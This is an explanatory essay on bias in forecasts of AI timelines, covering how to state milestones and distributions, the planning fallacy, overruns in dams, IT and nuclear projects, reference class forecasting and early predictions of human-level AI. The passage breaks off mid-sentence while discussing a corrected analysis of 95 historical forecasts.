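# Bias in forecasts of AI timelines, and whether AI-assisted AI research makes them shorter

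## What a timeline forecast is and how it can be biased

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Forecasters disagree widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median forecast for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this uncertainty, uses their forecasts as examples of short and long timelines.

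Large technical projects usually take longer than their planners expect, as self-driving cars have, so forecasts of AI timelines may be too early. But AI companies now use AI in their own research. If this speeds up the research, future milestones could arrive sooner than past progress would suggest, and the forecasts may be too late. A forecaster who accepts both arguments still has to work out which correction is larger.

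### Milestones, medians and distributions

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies what should have happened by then. The usual terms, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), have no precise boundary. Forethought's essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley, but once inside it they cannot agree on where it began. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several other events that people have in mind when they give a timeline, including the point at which AI has taken over AI research and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

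Small differences in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 a large survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

Some forecasters therefore write their milestones out in full. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", defined roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Others use a measured quantity, such as the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR estimates it for successive models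 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecast is best given as a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible arrival date is. A single year leaves most of this out, and Forethought's essay remarks that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because much of the probability lay in a long tail of later years. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A person who heard only "2028" or "2030" would have badly misunderstood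 him. He has since moved his dates forward, but the shape of his distribution is typical.

The average of the distribution would be an even worse summary. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that the average arrival date is undefined for anyone who allows some chance that AGI never arrives. The median is still defined as long as the chance of "never" is below one half.

Confusing these statistics has already led to false news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and in December 2025 it published a new forecasting model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, then compared the old mode with the new model's output for median settings and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's forecast did move later,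 but the change should be measured between his medians, which were 2028 in April 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026.

Survey results need similar care because few respondents give a whole probability curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Each researcher supplies a few pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst fits a continuous curve to each researcher's pairs, then combines the curves into one. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement, so a survey's headline year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

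### Bias and bad luck

A forecast is too early if the milestone arrives after the forecast date, and too late if it arrives before. Someone who gives honest medians should expect to be too early about half the time, so one missed date is weak evidence of bias. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a 73% chance that 2028 would pass without the AI he described.

Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes such errors as "systematic rather than random", and only a set of forecasts can reveal them. Suppose a forecaster gives median completion dates for ten unrelated projects. If the medians are sound, each project has an even chance of finishing late, and the chance that all ten do is one in 1,024. The chance that eight or more finish late is about 5%, so even eight late projects would be reason to suspect bias.

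A case for bias needs errors in unrelated forecasts, meaning forecasts about different projects, preferably made by people who did not copy one another. If ten people forecast the same milestone, one unforeseen obstacle can make all ten wrong, so their shared error is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Errors in expert forecasts of AI are sometimes balanced between too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates by which experts had thought various AI milestones were 50% likely to be reached. The dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and most of the errors were small.

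### Two traps in judging a record

That tally also illustrates the difficulty of grading forecasts before their dates have passed. One milestone, concerning an AI's choice of moves in a computer game, was forecast for 2026 but arrived in 2022, and was counted as soon as it arrived. Another, working out the laws of physics of a complex virtual world, was also forecast for 2026 but had not yet arrived, so nobody could grade it. Until its date passes, a forecast can be counted only if the milestone has already arrived, which means the forecast was too late. Forecasts with later dates that turn out to be too early are not yet in the tally, so the balance of six and six could shift once those dates pass.

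Grading only the forecasts whose dates have passed produces the opposite distortion. Suppose that in 2000 ten people each named a median year for some milestone, and their answers ran from 2005 to 2050 in steps of five years. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, all five forecasts that have come due were too early, and a grader who counts only those will find the group far too optimistic. But the middle of the ten answers lies between 2025 and 2030, so if the milestone arrives in 2028, the group as a whole did very well.

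Collectors of forecasts can build the same error into their data. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, gives an example in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a well-known collection of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no". People who expect AI soon also have more reason to write about it. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that such biases together shift the median forecast by less than a decade. It suspected a larger effect, around two decades, because optimists about a field are more likely to become experts in it (*Accuracy of AI Predictions*, 2015). Both numbers are rough guesses based on forecasts that differed by about a century, so they cannot simply be added to a present-day median that is only a few years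 away.

The other trap is that people remember the forecaster who named a startling date and was right, though a single success like that is poor evidence of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can even be a sign of bad judgement. An economist who predicts a crash every quarter will have predicted any crash that comes, while a more careful colleague, who rarely sees reason to forecast one, probably won't have. A list of those who foresaw the crash will therefore include a disproportionate number of reckless forecasters. They support the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, in three years of the newspaper's quarterly forecasts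 of interest rates and inflation, the experts who had been spectacularly right against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

People also remember bold forecasts that failed, and AI sceptics often quote them. The remedy for selective memory of either successes or failures is to grade everything a forecaster said, including the dull parts, but this is often impossible with old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found little to learn from past long-range forecasting exercises, because the forecasts were often too vague to grade and the forecasters rarely gave their confidence as numbers.

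### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, when the team had written a couple of chapters, he asked each member to write down privately how long they would need to submit a finished draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also judged this team slightly below average. He had not taken any of this into account in his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others'. The team finished the book eight years later.

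The members made their private estimates from the inside view, based on their own plan, chapters and progress so far. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means setting those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. Those projects, here the other curriculum teams, are the reference class. Kahneman warns that Fox's figures matched the result so closely by luck. He recommends the outside view on general grounds, as a starting point that the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case.

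Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that earlier ones ran late. There is considerable evidence of this tendency in ordinary work. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. Forecasts of AI partly fit this pattern. In Epoch AI's review of several published timeline models, those built on the inside view gave shorter timelines than those built on the outside view. This comparison cannot show which group was more accurate.

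An outside-view forecast depends on its reference class, which is hard to choose. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher predicting a novel's sales could compare it with all hardcover novels, which provide plenty of data but have little in common with the book, or with the same author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. The choice is harder for human-level AI, because nobody has completed such a project before. For new technologies, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets. These may be comparable even when the projects have nothing else in common, because they depend on how realistic planners are. The same reasoning applies to time. A forecaster can't learn from any earlier project how many years human-level AI will take, but might use a large set of past projects to estimate the proportion by which technical forecasts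 usually underestimate the time needed.

Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* complains that people now apply the term to many other kinds of argument, though it originally meant little more than forecasting from a reference class.

### Remaining work and the pace of progress

A simple identity shows how the two arguments about timelines fit together:

**waiting time = remaining work ÷ pace of progress**

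Remaining work is the progress still needed to reach the milestone, measured in years at the historical pace. The pace of progress is the average pace from now until the milestone, expressed as a multiple of the historical pace. METR used the same unit in November 2026 when it concluded that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

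The feedback argument is a claim about the pace of research, whereas the underestimation that Kahneman describes is an error about the work itself. According to the argument, AI that can do part of AI research speeds it up, which brings more capable AI sooner. The more capable AI does a larger part of the work, so the pace can rise again, and later milestones may arrive well before the dates that the historical pace implies. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate fit into months.

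Suppose a forecaster believes that 10 years of work remain, but the true figure is 15, and AI doubles the pace from the first day.

| Remaining work | Pace of progress | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1× | 10 years |
| 15 years | 1× | 15 years |
| 10 years | 2× | 5 years |
| 15 years | 2× | 7.5 years |

The forecaster has underestimated the work by a third, and the milestone still arrives two and a half years before her original date. In general, the milestone comes earlier than she expected if the pace exceeds her assumption by a larger factor than the work exceeds her estimate, which here is 1.5. A higher pace also reduces the effect of her mistake, because the five years of work she left out delay the milestone by only two and a half years.

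The timing of the speed-up also matters. If the pace stays at its historical level for five years and then doubles, the remaining 10 of the 15 years of work take another five years. The total wait is then 10 years, the same as she first said, although her reasons were wrong.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this arithmetic. If her figure of 10 years was a calendar forecast that already allowed for help from AI, dividing it by two counts that help twice. The other mistake is to use the speedup of individual researchers in the formula, which needs the pace of AI progress as a whole. Overall progress speeds up much less than researchers' output because research also needs computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very tentatively that AI may by now have to make researchers about ten times faster to keep overall progress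 at twice its old pace.

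## Student theses, construction and software: how late ordinary projects run

The worked example above assumed a forecaster who expected 10 years of work when 15 remained. Nobody can yet measure that error for human-level AI, but researchers have compared planned and actual completion dates for theses, dams, railways and software. Their results give some idea of how large a correction an AI timeline might need.

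### Forecasts of one's own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the final semester of their honours thesis, when they would submit it. Each student gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Their worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even those. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the real error was larger.

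Students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77), but most of their predicted dates were too early.

In a second study, researchers tested whether students name early dates to impress the interviewer. They asked 104 students to forecast when they would finish tasks planned for the coming week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and warned some of them that the forecasts would be checked against the results. The warning made no difference. Academic tasks took an average of 10.7 days, while the students had expected 5.8. The students had been 74% confident of meeting their dates for these tasks, and 37% of them did. In a third study, students thought aloud while forecasting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would carry out the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about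 past problems.

Kahneman and Tversky explained in 1977 why a forecast made this way comes out too early. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but many are possible. If twenty independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 36%. Planners who add an allowance for delay usually add too little, because they stay close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky also observed that the error often persists even when planners are penalized for it.

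Reminding people of their past projects is not enough to correct their optimism. In the fourth Waterloo study, students forecast when they would finish an hour-long computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Those who first recalled how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic. Another group also had to work out the finishing date that their own habits implied and describe how events could lead to it. This group forecast 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, but a student's typical error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the group that had no help. Students now erred in both directions, so their errors cancelled out in the average without getting smaller. An outside view may likewise give an AI forecaster a more reasonable median without making the arrival date any easier to predict.

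Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to forecast when other people would finish, and the observers predicted dates that were too late. If this carries over from student assignments to technology, the planning fallacy gives much more reason to distrust dates from people building AI than dates from outsiders.

### Large projects and their long tail

Bent Flyvbjerg of the University of Oxford has spent much of his career collecting the planned and actual results of large projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compared hydroelectric dams with other kinds of construction for a Canadian public inquiry. They measured a dam's duration from the decision to build it until it began earning revenue, and excluded inflation from its costs.

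| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun | Share finishing late | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 122% | 65% | 93% | 191 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 42% | 80% | 274 |
| Rail | 41% | 48% | 80% | 308 |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel power | 31% | 36% | 76% | 124 |
| Roads | 24% | 20% | 71% | 963 |
| Wind power | 13% | 22% | 64% | 53 |
| Power transmission | 8% | 8% | 12% | 50 |
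| Solar power | 1% | 0% | 22% | 39 |

A few very large overruns pull the averages up. The median dam cost 32% more than planned, while the average dam cost 96% more and the worst cost more than fifty times its estimate. Delays were less extreme. The median dam took 27% longer than planned and the average dam 42% longer.

The tail of cost overruns is longest in computing. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, assembled 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

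They found that cost overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the number above a given overrun ratio falls by a factor of only about 2.5 each time that ratio doubles. Delays in the 962 projects with usable schedules also follow a power law, but the number falls by a factor of about five with each doubling. Very long delays therefore occur, but less often than very large cost overruns.

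They attribute this to the way the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half with no links to others and one with links to 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component went over budget and the overrun spread along its links. Most runs therefore ended with small overruns and a few with enormous ones, and the 5,000 results also fitted a power law. The simulation shows only that such links could produce the tail. Still, if a problem in one part of AI research can hold up several others, a timeline distribution should have a long tail of late dates.

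Earlier studies of software found shorter delays. In three of those that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list, projects ran 22% or 23% over schedule on average, but in a fourth, of 106 projects at a single company, they took twice as long as estimated. In another study on the list, the Norwegian researchers Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen compared 42 projects. Teams that used flexible methods needed 9% more effort than they had estimated, and teams that worked through a fixed sequence of stages needed 29% more. Their schedule overruns differed less, at 10% and 15%.

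### Projects without a precedent

Human-level AI is closer to a first-of-a-kind project than to a road, whose builders can learn from thousands of earlier roads. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, used confidential records of 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants, most of them using new technology. More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Three characteristics explained most of the variation in the errors of the cost estimates: how far the technology departed from that of earlier plants, how thoroughly the planners had defined the project, and how complex the plant was. Planners can know all three early on. The finding is discouraging for AI forecasters, because human-level AI is new, complex and, as the dispute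 over the meaning of AGI shows, poorly defined.

The length of the delay to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, depends on which milestone is used to measure it. The 2016 plan scheduled a "first plasma" for 2025, and the plan announced in July 2024 has research operations starting in 2034. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* took its headline from that gap, but the two milestones are different. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the first plasma would have been a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, whereas the 2034 machine will be much more complete. Both plans include the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main fusion experiments, which has moved from 2035 to 2039. Counted from 2016, that wait has grown by about a fifth, from 19 years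 to 23, and it may grow again because 2039 is only a planned date. ITER blames the pandemic, quality problems and components that proved harder to make than expected, and concedes that some of its planning was too optimistic.

### Optimism, strategy and selection

Planners may sincerely believe their early dates, or they may knowingly understate the time and cost to get a project approved. Projects can also run late when every planner is honest and unbiased, if the client picks the proposal that happens to be most optimistic. Suppose five contractors estimate the cost of the same job, and each estimate has an independent 50% chance of being too low. The lowest estimate will be too low unless all five are too high, so it is too low 31 times out of 32.

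Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider the first two explanations and reject a third, bad luck. If luck alone were responsible, roughly half of the dams should have finished early, but 80% finished late. Planners should also have learned from their mistakes, yet overruns on dams have stayed the same for sixty years. This is strong evidence of bias, but not of which kind, because sincere optimists and calculating promoters both give low estimates.

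The students in the experiments had no contract to win and no rivals, yet they still finished later than they predicted, so honest optimism alone can produce forecasts that are too short. Evidence that forecasters slant their estimates on purpose has to come from what they admit or from how clients pay them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite earlier work in which a quarter of the demand forecasts for rail projects were reportedly slanted on purpose. They expect deliberate understatement to matter most where political and organisational pressure is high, and honest optimism to matter most where it is low.

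One could detect selection by comparing the winning proposals with the rejected ones. If selection explained all of the bias, the estimates for both groups taken together would show none. Dutch transport projects offer a partial test, because researchers know when their costs rose. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) finds that most of the overrun arose between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. During construction, most projects cost less than expected. A contractor's unrealistically low bid would normally lead to an overrun during construction, so low bids probably explain little of the Dutch overrun. Selection could still have happened earlier, when governments chose which projects to approve.

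AI forecasts can have all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to name an early date, and an anonymous survey respondent lacks that reason. If newspapers mainly report the boldest forecasts, the remedy is to collect the others as well. Adding years to every forecast makes sense only if the forecasters themselves are biased.

### From past overruns to a corrected date

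Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies it to a planned underground store for radioactive waste. A Swiss energy foundation commissioned the study from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects.

To find similar projects, the analysts tested whether overruns differed by more than chance between nuclear waste stores, nuclear power stations and underground mines. Overruns in the two nuclear groups did not, so the analysts combined those groups into a class of 200 projects for schedules. They left out the mines, whose cost overruns were smaller. They then sorted the 200 delays from smallest to largest. Half of the projects had run over schedule by 40% or less, and 80% by 104% or less. From this ranking, the analysts read off the extra time, or uplift, for whatever degree of certainty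 the client wanted.

Take a nuclear project with a ten-year schedule that starts in January 2027. Its planners expect to finish in January 2037, but the record of the class gives these dates:

| Chance of finishing by then | Uplift | Duration | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10 years | January 2037 |
| 20% | 20% | 12 years | January 2039 |
| 50% | 40% | 14 years | January 2041 |
| 80% | 104% | 20.4 years | May 2047 |
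| 95% | 163% | 26.3 years | April 2053 |

The planners have about a one in twenty chance of meeting their own date. The corrected median is four years later, and the distribution has a much longer tail on the late side.

All of this assumes that the new project is as risky as the average member of its class. Planners usually believe that theirs is better, and the Swiss study allows an adjustment only on hard evidence, since otherwise the optimism would return. Kahneman and Tversky give the planner's opinion a definite weight instead:

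**corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)**

Here ρ is the correlation between such experts' past estimates and the results. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If such experts have no record of success (ρ = 0), the corrected estimate is the class average, whatever their argument. There are no past results from which to calculate ρ for human-level AI, so forecasters have to judge how much weight the inside view deserves.

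If AI research overran as much as the nuclear projects did, the corrected median for the remaining work would be 1.4 times the forecaster's estimate. To cancel that correction, research would have to average 1.4 times the pace she assumed, or about twice the assumed pace for 80% certainty.

British transport planners have used the method on costs for years. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an uplift based on an outside view, such as a reference class. An earlier table from the department set rail uplifts at 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. There is some evidence that this works. The department reports that in later research on rail, costs rose by only 7% on average across the stages of a project once estimates included the uplifts and contingencies then in use.

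### Disputes over the size of the bias

The British rail research also shows a weakness in many overrun figures. It compared final costs with estimates that excluded contingency funds. Planners might have had the extra money in reserve, so a measured bias of 20% did not mean that they had expected to spend 20% too little.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Early estimates tend to be lower than later ones, so counting from an early decision makes the overrun larger. Results also vary between samples. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten exceeded their budgets. In the Dutch data, overruns were about as common as underruns, and the average project cost 16.5% more than planned. Flyvbjerg's IT sample probably makes projects look better than they are,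 because only 29 of the 367 firms his team approached supplied data, and the sample excludes abandoned projects.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier defend measuring overruns from the decision to build, at least for forecasts made at that point. They warn that if planners adjust an early estimate using overruns measured from the later contract price, the adjustment will be far too small. Likewise, people who forecast AI timelines before anyone knows the method should not base their adjustment on projects with finished designs.

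A deeper dispute is about changes of scope. If a city asks for a longer railway halfway through, the extra cost hardly proves that the first estimate was biased. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that such changes are so common that planners should expect them, and that failing to allow for them is what really causes the overrun. This is reasonable advice for planners, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, since any surprise can count as something they should have foreseen. The RAND study is better evidence because Merrow and colleagues adjusted their estimates for changes in scope and still found large errors. They also concluded that inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather were not the main causes.

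### Solar power and other exceptions

Some projects finish on time. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, the average solar plant opened on schedule and cost 1% more than planned. Only 22% of solar plants were late, compared with 93% of nuclear power stations.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects do best when they are fast and modular, and worst when they are slow and made to order. A solar farm, for example, is built by installing the same panel many times, so a faulty panel does not delay the next one and the crew improves with practice. The same approach can work for projects that look like single large structures. They cite the extension of the Madrid Metro, whose builders divided the work into modules and delivered each as fast as possible. AI development is somewhat similar, since companies train one model after another and can learn from each. But these figures show only that builders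 can predict how long a familiar kind of plant will take, not how well anyone predicted the improvement of solar technology itself, which would be the closer parallel to an AI timeline.

Modularity can't be the whole explanation either. Wind farms also repeat one unit many times, yet 64% of those in the sample finished late, and the average schedule overrun across all the wind projects, late or not, was 22%.

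## Early predictions of human-level AI, from 1957 to 2012

The founders of artificial intelligence predicted when a machine would be as capable as a person without knowing what such a machine would look like. Sceptics have quoted their failed predictions ever since. Most of the quotations are genuine, but they come from a handful of people, and a journalist may have invented one of the most famous.

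### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

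His evidence was a few working programs, which he describes in the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). His own group had a program that found proofs of theorems. Others had built one that played a fair game of checkers, one that designed small electric motors, and one that composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. He admitted that there were still very few successful examples. He was forecasting from the inside view, judging by how fast his own young field was moving.

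IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction instead of 10. That error is far larger than the typical overrun on a dam or a nuclear power station. The other three predictions are harder to grade, because Simon did not specify which theorems were important or how many critics had to like the music. According to Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon said in a 1994 interview that all of them had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. A factor of four implied 1997, so if Langlois has this right, Simon's second chess forecast was exact, though he made it only three years ahead. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology"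 and said he would make them again.

Some early researchers also expected the essence of great chess playing to be the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review of old predictions and the reactions to them. Deep Blue could do little except play chess. Researchers also underestimated the computing power they would need. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that computer. The planning fallacy does not fully explain these errors. A student who underestimates how long a thesis will take at least knows what it requires, but the founders of AI did not know which problems they had to solve, so they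 could not have corrected their dates by allowing for ordinary delays.

### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and providing some face-to-face services.

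This is a weak defence, because comparative advantage determines who should do which job, and people would still have jobs even if machines did every job better. Langlois quotes Simon's own example, in which computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. The firm should then give the investment decisions to the computers and the grievances to the executives.

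In a 1960 essay that Langlois discusses, Simon also predicted that "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would arrive in much less than 25 years. It had not arrived by 1985. Simon qualified this prediction in the same essay, writing that machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from matching the brain's problem-solving. Langlois thinks the essay's economic predictions, that machines would take over routine tasks and people would move into flexible ones, have held up remarkably well.

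### Minsky, Good and their critics

Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years.

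Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. His fellow researcher Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that human-level AI would take between four and four hundred years. I find this recollection less convincing than his denial, because Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981.

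The mathematician I. J. Good moved his forecasts later over time. In 1959 he argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one and so set off an "explosion", an early form of the feedback argument. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, although the two milestones are not quite the same.

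Other scientists objected from the start. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", never to make negative predictions. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his opinion of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky and McCarthy argued for optimism at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

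Forecasts in the first known survey were also more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median was around 2014.

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have exaggerated it. Most early publications on AI contained no timeline, and doubters may have had less reason to write one down. He guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he acknowledges that this is hard to judge without hindsight.

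### The Fifth Generation project

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. One such program, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser interprets this second wave of hype as mainly about such commercial products. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned colleagues against raising expectations too high.

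Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year campaign to build a machine that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The project ended in 1992. According to a *New York Times* report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, it had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had changed direction while the project kept to the path chosen in 1982. Bibel (1992), a specialist, was kinder in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praising the project's use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software,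 and the enormous gains it had shown from parallel computing.

This project would count as on time in a study of schedule overruns, because it lasted ten years as planned. When a programme has a fixed end date, overly optimistic planning leads to missing results instead of delay. Statistics on late completion therefore understate how often ambitious research disappoints.

### Ninety-five timelines and a spreadsheet error

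Famous quotations are a poor guide to what forecasters typically said. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI. Of the predictions, 95 were timelines, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a survey with its median answer, so a survey of dozens of researchers counted the same as one person's remark. If someone had given a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

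The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 (36%) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. This included 21 of the 62 forecasts by people labelled experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

That conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority" as opposed to, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were therefore in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's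 background:

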